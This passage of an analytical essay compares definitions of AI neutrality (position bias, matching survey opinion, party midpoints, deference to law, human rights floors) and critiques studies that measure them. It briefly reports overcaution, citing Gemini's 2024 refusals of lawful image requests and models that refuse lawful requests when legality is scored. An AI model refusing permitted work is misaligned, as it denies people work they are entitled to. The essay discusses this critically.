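The car example is fairly good evidence that position decides when two options are close in value, but the options may still differ in value. Suppose a model's utility for X is 0.5 higher than for Y, the model adds a bonus of 2 to whichever option comes first, and the variances add up to 1. By the Thurstonian formula, it picks X 99% of the time when X comes first and 7% when Y does. The average is 53%, which looks like indifference, although the model would pick X 69% of the time without the bonus.

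If the bonus is the same for every question, averaging doesn't change the number of lives at which two groups balance, because the average is exactly 50% only when the utilities are equal. But that number becomes harder to find, because a study that asks each question ten times can't reliably tell 53% from 50%.

The better predictions are weaker evidence for the indifference theory. The utility model has no term for position, so it can't fit answers that depend on it. Averaging removes that dependence, so it would improve the predictions whether the dependence reflects indifference or a bias.

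Repeating the car test with smaller steps between offers could help settle the matter. If GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, it should take $3,100 in both orders. If it keeps answering "A" until the offer reaches $6,000, it has either a wide range of incomparability or a position bias strong enough to outweigh a real preference. The published steps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000 are too large to distinguish these cases. Until someone runs the finer test, studies should report the results for each order alongside the average.

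### Whether a model can draw fairly

Averaging may be right for estimating preferences, but each of the hospital's patients appears in only one prompt, in one order. If the software lists patients alphabetically, a model that chooses by position gives the place to the patient whose surname comes first. If the software shuffles the list first, the shuffle gives each patient an almost exactly equal chance, even though the model is the same.

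*LLMs are Bayesian* (2025) traces order dependence to positional encodings, the part of a model's design that encodes each word's position in the text. It proposes judging models by their average over random orders and using such averages to reduce the effect. If that account is right, testers should expect some order dependence from the architecture itself.

Recent models' choices can still depend on the order of the options. LechMazur (2026) asked models to compare pairs of stories in both orders. In one example, GPT-5.4 chose whichever story came first. The lowest rate of such reversals was 20%, for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, which had a coverage of only 55%. Some reversals may reflect stories of equal quality.

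It is also unclear whether newer models are improving. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models grew larger, but *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors. These findings may be compatible, since the first concerns choices between outcomes and the second judgments based on a series of evidence.

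These experiments asked for judgments, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves when told to toss a coin. Still, they give reason to doubt that it would pick each side equally often. A tester can check by requesting the toss 400 times with the options in each order and comparing the results for the two orders.

It is safer for the hospital to use an ordinary random number generator and have the model decide only whether the two claims are equal. A tester should then include pairs with clearly unequal claims, such as one patient who stands to gain ten years of life and another who stands to gain a week. Otherwise a model that ignored the patients' records and called every pair equal would get a perfect score.

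## Match with what a population thinks

Under this definition, a neutral model adds no opinion of its own and reflects the opinions that a reference population already holds. A lottery between two patients can therefore be uneven. If the reference population is the public and 70% of it would pick patient X, the model could pick X in 70% of its runs.

### Four versions of the definition

Suppose a newspaper asks the town's residents about the hospital's treatment programme. 60% want to expand it, 30% want to keep it as it is and 10% want to close it. A model could reflect this survey in four ways:

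- It gives the majority's answer, which is "expand" every time.
- It reproduces the spread of answers, so it recommends expansion in 60% of runs, no change in 30% and closure in 10%.
- It stands at the midpoint between the parties. If one party wants to expand the programme and the other wants to close it, the midpoint is to keep it, although only 30% of residents want that.
- It includes every view with real support. A single answer then describes all three positions, provided that 10% counts as real support.

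*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls reproducing the spread of a population's views "distributional pluralism". It calls including every reasonable view "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable.

Each version has a drawback. A model that follows the majority can reverse its advice when support for a policy slips from 51% to 49%. A model that reproduces the spread of opinion avoids such jumps, but each resident sees only one sampled answer, and one in ten would be told that the programme should close. An answer that covers every view treats all residents alike, but the hospital's software can't act on it because it contains no verdict.

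### Distances between opinion distributions

To test whether a model reproduces the spread, a tester asks it the survey question many times and compares the two sets of percentages. The simplest measure is total variation. It adds up the differences for each answer and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p is the share of survey respondents who chose a given answer, and q is the model's share for the same answer. The result is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the survey.

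Total variation ignores the order of the answers, although closing the programme is further from expanding it than keeping it is. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It measures how many steps the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the survey. For three ordered answers, one step apart, the formula is

W = |p₁ − q₁| + |(p₁ + p₂) − (q₁ + q₂)|

The table applies both measures to three imaginary models.

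| | Expand | Keep | Close | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Models A and B both recommend expansion 20 percentage points less often than the population does. A replaces the missing answers with the option one step away and B with the option two steps away, so only the Wasserstein distance gives them different scores. Model C is perfectly neutral if neutrality means giving the majority's answer, but it scores worst on both distances.

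Small samples inflate these distances. Even a model that matched the survey exactly would show an average total variation of about 0.05 with 100 runs and about 0.11 with 20 runs.

Some studies instead measure how close the model's answer is to each person's answer and then average over people. This measure favours a model that always gives the middle-ranked resident's answer (here "expand") over one that reflects the disagreement. Model C is on average 0.5 steps from a resident's answer, while a model that reproduced the 60/30/10 split perfectly would be 0.66 steps away, because it would often give a supporter of expansion one of the other answers.

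### What survey comparisons have found

Much of this research builds on two data sets. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) created OpinionQA to compare models with social groups in the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, extended the comparison to other countries. According to *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Durmus and colleagues found that models' answers were biased towards Western views, and that asking a model to answer for a particular population could produce harmful stereotypes. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used GlobalOpinionQA with a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which, like total variation, ignores the order of the answers.

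Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and scored how close its most frequent answer was to each respondent's. Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, where 1 is complete agreement. The models agreed more with richer and more educated people, and with people in more Western countries. A respondent's country alone explained about as much of the variation in scores as 15 social characteristics together.

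Despite its high score, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 73% of the questions it answered, so it can't reproduce the spread of European opinion on those questions where Europeans disagree. The main comparison also leaves out eight questions that not every model answered. Most of these concern controversial topics or specific institutions, where a tester would most want to know whether a model is neutral.

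The Economist ran a broader test in 2026, which Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes at length. The magazine gave 25 models questions from the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. The answers place each model and country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic security to an emphasis on personal freedom. Most models landed near the Western democracies, but their answers were generally more secular and put more emphasis on personal freedom. Grok's answers combined an emphasis on personal freedom with more traditional values.

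The Economist also used questions from a regular poll of American voters. Most models leaned left when asked in English, and all except DeepSeek V3.2 favoured affirmative action for women and minorities. Grok models were closer to the centre on economics but as liberal as the others on social issues.

A model's developer is a poor predictor of its position on the map. Tunguz (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 are nearly identical, while R1 is far from another DeepSeek model, V4 Flash.

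The Economist's results are good evidence that many models' values differ from those of the average citizen in most countries. They are weaker evidence about the spread of values within a country, because the map shows averages. A country divided between devout and secular citizens can have the same average as one where everybody is moderately religious. Models may also have memorized the survey. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results.

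### The midpoint between parties

Elections offer another reference point, since parties publish positions on many issues at once. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models for a total of 148,302 texts in Swedish before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and social media posts, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively.

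A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the stance of each text. The researchers scored texts from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against) and averaged the scores for each proposal, using only the neutrally worded requests. They compared these averages with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. The parties' positions were −2, −1, +1 or +2.

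All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at average distances between 1.45 and 1.52, but no model's distances to any two parties differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models tend to land near the centre of Swedish politics.

The distances are weak support for that description. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal. Since no party has a position of 0, the model would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and "closest" to whichever held the mildest positions. All the published distances fall in this range, from 1.45 to 1.92. We can't tell from them whether a model holds centrist views, avoids taking sides, or sides with different parties on different issues.

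A model can also average near zero while writing many one-sided texts. Grok's average was −0.459 on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. It wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 balanced, and refused three times.

On the same proposal, whether Grok looks like an outlier depends on the reference point. It looks like one next to the other five models, which averaged +0.827. But three parties were at +2, one was at −1 and four were at −2, for an average of −0.375, and Grok was much closer to that than the other models were. Weighting parties by their votes would probably move the average further towards opposition, because the Social Democrats, the largest party, opposed the proposal. Grok also stood out from the other models on several migration and crime proposals, but a tester needs the parties' positions to tell whether its answers were unusual in Swedish politics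 too.

The neutral wording may also have pushed the models towards supporting the proposals. One of the study's examples asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which a cooperative writer would answer with arguments for the euro. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally worded proposal. Human coders had also not yet finished checking the classifier.

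In Denmark, researchers asked models for their own positions and for voting advice. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes the study, which used data collected in February and March 2026. All the models scored at or to the left of the centre on questions from a Danish candidate test. The researchers also presented candidates' answers as the views of fictitious voters and asked which party each voter should choose. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never gave the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

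If a party never comes first even though some of the fictitious voters have the views of its own candidates, that is a warning sign. A good adviser would recommend a party more often if more of the voters agreed with it, so equal numbers of recommendations would not be the right target. The most direct check is to count how often a model recommends the party of the candidate whose answers it received.

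### Coverage of views

A model can also reflect a population within a single answer by including the views that people hold. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions on politics, values and everyday life. Each participant answered three questions, voted on statements that other participants had written, and rated how well the answers of eight models represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one view. A model covers a view if the group's average rating is at least 4, and its score for a question is

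coverage = views covered / all views

Adjusted for differences between questions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models covers it raises the score to only 0.69.

The participants held six distinct views on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33. About 66% of participants held one of those two views, so its score was 0.66 when the researchers weighted views by popularity. The other seven models covered none of the six.

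The ranking also depends on the questions. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score overall but the lowest on the 15 political questions. The model o4-mini came first on those 15 but second to last on the other 45. A company could truthfully advertise either model as the one that represents the most views.

The small size of the groups is a reason for caution about the test. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the method sometimes divided them into more than 15 groups. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four views and scored 0.25, but that view had a weight of only 1.7%, which is about one person. The unweighted score can therefore count one participant's opinion as a view with real support.

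Because the threshold is high, an answer that gave six views one fair sentence each might get a 3 from everybody and cover none of them, while an answer that argued for the most popular view would cover at least one. Low coverage is therefore not clear evidence that a model left views out.

A tester should also check for views that nobody holds, because a model could raise its coverage by listing every possible position. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people support. If people hold six views and a model lists ten, including five of those six, its coverage is 83% and its validity is 50%.

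Developers can train models to cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this works even for relatively small ones. But the improvement may not hold in real conversations, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views when they have information about what the user believes. Testers should include prompts in which the user states an opinion.

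### Training towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a population. They chose a citizens' assembly as the target, a group of people selected by lot to deliberate on a public question. Their assembly was a simulation:

1. They took profiles of real people from US census data, including age, gender, occupation, income and state, and randomly labelled each person a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability.
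2. For each of 12,746 questions, they had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, play six of these citizens. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes.
3. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 80% of the questions, so that its probability of choosing an outcome would match the share of votes. If four of the six citizens preferred an outcome, the target was 67%.

On the remaining questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the model's political bias was "visibly reduced". Their evidence is a map that compares models' preferences with those of simulated politicians, and they give no figure for the size of the change.

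The rise in agreement shows that a developer can move a model's choices towards a target, including on questions outside the training set. It is weaker evidence that the model now reflects what Americans think, because six votes are a very small sample. If 60% of a population prefers an outcome, six random members will produce a majority for the other side 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time.

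The instructions to the simulated citizens also differed by party, telling Democrats not to assume "far left ideologies" and Republicans not to assume "moderate ideologies". This probably put the target further right than symmetrical instructions would have, so some of the reduction in left-leaning bias may come from the prompt. The citizens voted without discussion, so the procedure was closer to an opinion poll than to an assembly.

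### The choice of reference population

Every version of this definition needs a reference population, and the choice of population can change whether a model counts as neutral. Suppose the town's chatbot users are younger than the average resident and split 75/20/5 on the treatment programme. A model that matched the residents exactly would have a total variation distance of 0.15 from the users.

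National politics can have the same effect. Bruinsma and colleagues found that models had no clear preference for any Swedish party, whereas in a similar study with American parties, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. They suggest that Sweden's generally more left-leaning politics may play a role. Moving a model to the American midpoint might therefore move it away from the Swedish one.

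A tester who uses the whole world as the reference population still has to choose how to weight it, for example by giving each person or each country the same weight. Wightman and colleagues chose not to adjust for population, so that large countries wouldn't dominate. As a result, each country was weighted by the number of people the survey had reached there.

*Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes that regulators compare models with World Values Survey samples country by country. This would at least make the reference population explicit, but a chatbot often lacks information about where its user lives, and the user's language is an imperfect substitute. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked four models 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that the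 answers clustered more by language than by model. A Chinese speaker in Canada may therefore get answers that reflect different values from those an English-speaking neighbour gets.

The best population to match probably depends on who is affected by the answers. For a model used in a public hospital, that is the people who pay for the hospital and depend on it. A chatbot with users in every country has no equally obvious population, so its developer should name the one it chose.

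### Unjust and uninformed opinion

Even with the right population, matching its opinions can make a model unfair. Suppose 70% of the public would choose patient X over a patient from group Y because they dislike that group. A model that copies the public will choose X in 70% of cases where the two patients' claims are equal. It matches the population perfectly but doesn't give every person equal weight. The Moral Machine's questions about self-driving cars showed that people would rather save some kinds of people than others, but the fact that people have this preference doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it.

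Opinion can also rest on mistakes. Some residents may want to close the programme because they wrongly believe the treatment doesn't work, and a model that reflects their view passes the mistake on to others. The problem is worse where a government controls the news. The Economist describes a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less media freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the government, compared with their answers in English. If censorship has shaped public opinion in the same direction, those answers would match survey results and so count as neutral under this definition.

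Some researchers treat representing opinion and being neutral as separate properties. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting minority views, and that an answer with several views can seem biased. Across the seven models they could compare with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's ratings of perceived slant, higher coverage went with more perceived slant (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this correlation as proof that covering many views is different from giving safe, centrist answers. With only seven models, though, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. The distinction is still sound, because a model that always recommends keeping the treatment programme is exactly at the midpoint between the two parties but covers only one of three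 views.

Defenders of the definition can reply on democratic grounds that somebody's values will shape the model's answers, and that if the public's don't, a company's will. They can also argue that matching public opinion gives each citizen an equal say, including citizens the developers would never meet. Mazeika and colleagues add that citizens' assemblies choose members by lot to get a representative sample, and that the assemblies' design reduces bias and polarization. Real deliberation could also correct some factual mistakes before anyone votes.

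This is a good argument against letting developers choose a model's values in private, but a less convincing defence of copying polls. An informed assembly can still be prejudiced, and most democracies limit what a majority may do to a minority. A hospital could follow public opinion on how much to spend on the programme and still refuse to let a poll decide whether patients from group Y may enter it. Democratic principles also give more authority to laws passed by elected representatives than to a newspaper's survey.

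## Deference to law

A model that defers to law leaves contested value questions to the legislators who make the law and the courts and officials who apply it. In one version of this definition, the neutral answer is whatever the law prescribes. In the other, the law only sets limits, so the model rules out unlawful options and treats all lawful ones as open.

Suppose a statute bans selection by group and requires the hospital to fill places by date of referral unless it first publishes a different rule. The administrator asks which rule the hospital should use.

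| Possible rule | Legal status | Model that gives the law's answer | Model that stays within the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of referral | Default | Recommends it | Treats it as open |
| Greatest medical benefit | Allowed | Doesn't recommend it | Treats it as open |
| Lottery | Allowed | Doesn't recommend it | Treats it as open |
| Preference for group X | Banned | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The first model settles the question. The second rules out only one of the four options, so it still needs another definition of neutrality, such as refusal to rank, for the other three.

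The versions differ even more when the question is about the law itself. If a resident asks whether date of referral is a fair default, the first model can only repeat the statute, so it always supports the status quo. The second can discuss alternatives, since residents of a democracy may lawfully campaign for a new statute. But anyone who uses the second version has to specify whether "lawful" refers to actions or opinions. In a country with strong protection of free speech, a resident may lawfully argue that the hospital should select patients by group, although the hospital may not lawfully do so.

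The first version is easy to score where the law is clear, because a tester can count the answers that match it. The second needs two error rates, one for unlawful requests the model helps with and one for lawful requests it refuses. If a test contains 60 lawful requests and 40 unlawful ones, a model that refuses all 100 never helps with anything unlawful, but it wrongly refuses 60 lawful requests. A good bar exam result can't replace these measurements. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that most existing evaluations measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether models comply with the law.

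### The case for using law

The main arguments come from legal scholars and computer scientists who want AI systems to obey the law. They address whose values a model should follow, though neutrality isn't their main subject.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They criticize the alternative of "value-alignment", in which the developer usually adds its own ethical constraints. These constraints become controversial when they override lawful requests. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races.

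O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but argue that no other single source of values has more legitimacy in a republic. In the United States, a bill must pass two chambers with different electorates, and independent courts can review the result. People also agree more about where to find the law than about where to find the right ethics, and the legal system has procedures for settling disputes over what a law means.

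Kolt and colleagues add that lawmaking is meant to be public and that officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Law can also be revised. When a parliament amends a statute, the target for a law-following model changes without any decision by the developer.

These are good reasons to prefer law to a company's private rulebook, but they support the second version of the definition much better than the first. O'Keefe and colleagues want users to direct their agents within legal limits, and they expect this to permit agents with a greater variety of values. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour. Neither paper argues that the law's answer to a moral question is neutral. A parliament that makes date of referral the default has preferred one value to another, perhaps by a single vote, and a model that recommends the same rule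 favours the same value.

The argument from legitimacy may also weaken over time. Kolt and colleagues warn of a circular process in which AI systems help write and interpret the laws that govern them. If a model had helped draft the hospital statute, following it wouldn't leave the question entirely to the public.

Researchers have only begun to work out the details. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars and doesn't try to state a consensus.

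### The Moral Machine and the German rule

Law and public opinion conflict most clearly over self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, visitors chose who should die when a car could not avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries.

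The sample was huge but not representative, because people chose to take part and many of them were young, male and college-educated. The results are therefore better evidence that these preferences are widespread than of their exact strength in any country.

Germany had already rejected one of the three. In June 2017, the German Ethics Commission, appointed by the transport minister and chaired by a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving*. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

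The commission's rules were nonbinding recommendations. The law firm Bird & Bird reports that on 23 August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement them (*German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*). Part of rule 9 became binding through the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

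Suppose a car must hit either a child or an 80-year-old, and 80% of the population would spare the child. A model that matches the population spares the child in 80% of runs, while one that defers to German law must ignore age. The law doesn't prescribe a result, so a car that always brakes and stays in its lane complies even when the child is in that lane. A tester should therefore swap the two people and check that the car's path stays the same, rather than check for an even split between children and old people.

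The other preferences fit the German rules better. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, and rule 9 leaves some room for saving more people. It isn't obvious how a programmer can reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against one another, but one possible answer depends on when the choice is made. A general setting that reduces injuries can lower everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be in an accident, whereas a car that hits one pedestrian to save two others sacrifices an identified person.

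The commission also described a case that a simple lawful/unlawful score would get wrong. Under rule 8, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. The commission thought that courts can make such judgments afterwards, knowing the circumstances, but that nobody can readily program them. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar problem with drivers who break the speed limit in a medical emergency. Legislators write many laws expecting that people will sometimes break them, so a machine that never did might behave in a way nobody intended.

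The German rule shows deference to law at its best, because it protects old people from a widespread preference for sacrificing them. But that protection depends on what German lawmakers decided. If another country required cars to spare the young, a model that followed that law would be just as neutral under this definition.

### Which country's law applies

A tester therefore has to know which country's law to test against. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates and where its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

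Suppose the law in the hospital's country ranks patients by date of referral, while the law in the model developer's country ranks them by medical benefit. Patient Y was referred first, but patient X would benefit more. The neutral answer is Y under the hospital's law and X under the developer's. The hospital's law is the sensible choice because the decision takes effect in the hospital's country and the hospital must obey that law anyway.

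A general chatbot is a harder case for deference to law. If a student asks whether assisted dying is wrong, the answer doesn't put a decision into effect in any country. A model that based its answer on local law would change it when she crossed into a country with a different law, even though she asked about morality. The model would be more accurate if it told her what each country allows and left the moral question open, but that is closer to refusal to rank than to deference.

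For questions that have a legal answer, testers can name a country in the prompt and then change it. The model's answer should change if and only if the two countries' laws differ. A model that applies American law everywhere would fail this test, even if it scored perfectly on questions about American law. The prompt should also give a date, because a legislature may have amended the statute after the model's training.

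### Silent and disputed law

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that even in a single country, law covers only a small part of what people value. No statute covers whether to forgive a friend, for example. The first version of the definition gives no answer here, and the second allows every option. A claim that a model matches the law on 95 of 100 questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many questions they discarded because no law applied.

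A law can fail to address the hard part of a question. The German act forbids weighting people by age but has no explicit rule on whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, says the commission's report paved the way for the act but refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

When the law is disputed, the model has to answer before courts can settle the matter. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation. This would make the model's reasoning easier to check, but the methods can lead to different answers, because textualism follows the plain meaning of the words and purposivism follows the aim of the law.

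Suppose the statute gives the place to the patient with "the earliest referral". X's doctor referred her in March for a different illness and in June for this one, and Y's doctor referred him for this one in May. On a literal reading, the place goes to X because of her March referral. If the statute's aim was to help whoever has waited longest for this treatment, it should go to Y. A developer who chooses one method of interpretation is therefore in effect choosing which patient gets the place. Until a court decides, the accurate answer is that the law is unsettled, and a good test would accept that answer.

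### Unjust laws and official ideologies

The most serious objection is that a law can be clear and unjust. Suppose parliament amends the hospital statute so that patients from group X always come first. A model that always chooses X would be perfectly neutral under the first version. Under the second, a model would have to treat equal access for both groups as a closed option.

Kolt and colleagues think a robustly aligned AI system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about other cases, such as tax laws that mainly harm a minority too weak to change them. They also warn that a system that chooses which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law and, in time, the rule of law.

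An exception for unjust laws therefore seems necessary, but someone has to apply it. If the developer does, it again decides the hardest cases by its own values, which deference was meant to prevent. Defenders could instead limit deference to countries with free elections and independent courts, since much of O'Keefe and colleagues' argument depends on such institutions. That limit would exclude many bad laws, but democracies have also passed racially discriminatory laws, and someone would still have to decide which countries qualify.

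Some laws prescribe political values directly. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whereas the United States' procurement rules on neutral AI concern what the government buys. Article 4 of the Measures requires those who provide or use such services to uphold the "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

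A model that refuses to argue against the socialist system correctly defers to this law. If it wrote equally good speeches for and against that system, it would do well on a test with paired prompts but would probably break the law. The two definitions conflict here, and better measurement cannot reconcile them.

Article 4 also requires measures to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. On the hospital question, the Chinese rules would therefore push a model towards treating patients from X and Y alike. The article favours giving people equal weight but rules out treating political sides equally, so describing a model that follows it as simply neutral or not neutral would be misleading.

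### Human rights as a common floor

One way to address these problems is to treat international human rights law as a minimum standard for national law. Kolt and colleagues mention this as a possible response to unjust domestic laws. A model would follow the law of the relevant country unless that law violated a human right. The amended hospital statute would fail this test because it discriminates between groups. Two studies have compared models' answers with human rights principles.

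Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) studied trade-offs between rights and other goals in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They used a model to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right. The scenarios cover 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two levels of severity and three situations: normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster. The researchers translated the scenarios into seven more languages, for a total of 1,152, and tested eleven models on them. Scores range from 1 (the model strongly rejects the limitation) to 5 (the model strongly endorses it).

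All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. Most models also endorsed limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

The researchers then told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, their scores under the two instructions differed by an average of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which averaged 2.27 without instructions, came close to 5 as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4.

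These results are strong evidence that most of the tested models didn't apply one stable standard. If the models treated human rights as a minimum standard, changing the language or adding a one-sentence instruction shouldn't change that standard. The individual scores are less certain, because GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers. Two human graders gave the same score in only 56% of a sample, though they were within one point of each other in 95%.

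It is also unclear which score would count as compliance with the Declaration. Article 29 allows legal limits on rights to protect other people's rights, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. Samway and colleagues left that article out of their scenarios. A model that always scored 1 would reject even a brief evacuation order during a flood, so the lowest score isn't necessarily the most faithful to the Declaration.

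Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, asked whether making models less Western makes them more likely to violate human rights. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Five older models answered questions from the World Values Survey. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration or of one of three regional charters. The table gives the percentage of answers judged to be violations.

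| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| African | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models least aligned with Western countries' values, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That figure compares them with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. They also found that GPT-3.5 was about as Western as GPT-4, yet its violation rate was almost the same as Qwen's. Under the Arab and Southeast Asian charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. With five models and such small gaps, the evidence for a general trade-off between moving away from Western values and respecting human rights is weak.

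The counting rule is also questionable. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man", which can reasonably be called contrary to equal dignity. But the judges also counted GPT-4's answer that election officials or others "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, even though GPT-4 was describing a violation of political rights without approving of it. In a check of 150 answers, the judges' verdicts matched the final human classification 91% of the time, but the human annotators had disagreed with each other on 12%, mostly about gender equality and discrimination.

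GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, but three different models had the most, depending on the charter. A tester who wants a common minimum standard must therefore choose which text to use. The Universal Declaration is the obvious candidate, but it isn't a binding treaty, and the treaties that followed bind only the states that ratified them. The United States hasn't ratified the main treaty on economic and social rights, and China hasn't ratified the one on civil and political rights.

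Human rights can still set a minimum standard for the clearest cases. Few defenders of any charter would let a hospital turn patients away because they belong to group Y. But rights also conflict with each other, as free expression does with privacy, and a list of rights doesn't determine which should prevail. The administrator can't use the list to decide whether date of referral is fairer than a lottery, either.

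## Scoring the same answers by every definition

Two definitions of neutrality can differ in theory and still give most models similar ratings. A tester can find out how much the choice of definition matters by scoring the same set of answers by each one.

### An invented comparison of five models

In this invented example, a hospital has one free place in a treatment programme, which can go to one patient who needs all of it or to two patients who need half each. All the patients would gain equally. The Y side always arrived first, and the law requires first come, first served. Five models each decide three cases 100 times. The table shows how often each model picks the X side, and what share of the public would pick it.

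| Case | Public | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 X against 1 Y | 70% | 50% | Declines | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| 1 X against 2 Y | 40% | 0% | Declines | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 X against 1 Y | 90% | 100% | Declines | 50% | 90% | 0% |

The next table scores these answers by five definitions. A dash means that the model never picked a side, so it has no score.

| Definition and score | A | B | C | D | E |
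|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for persons: larger group chosen in the two unequal cases | (100 + 100) / 2 = 100% | – | (50 + 50) / 2 = 50% | (60 + 90) / 2 = 75% | (100 + 0) / 2 = 50% |
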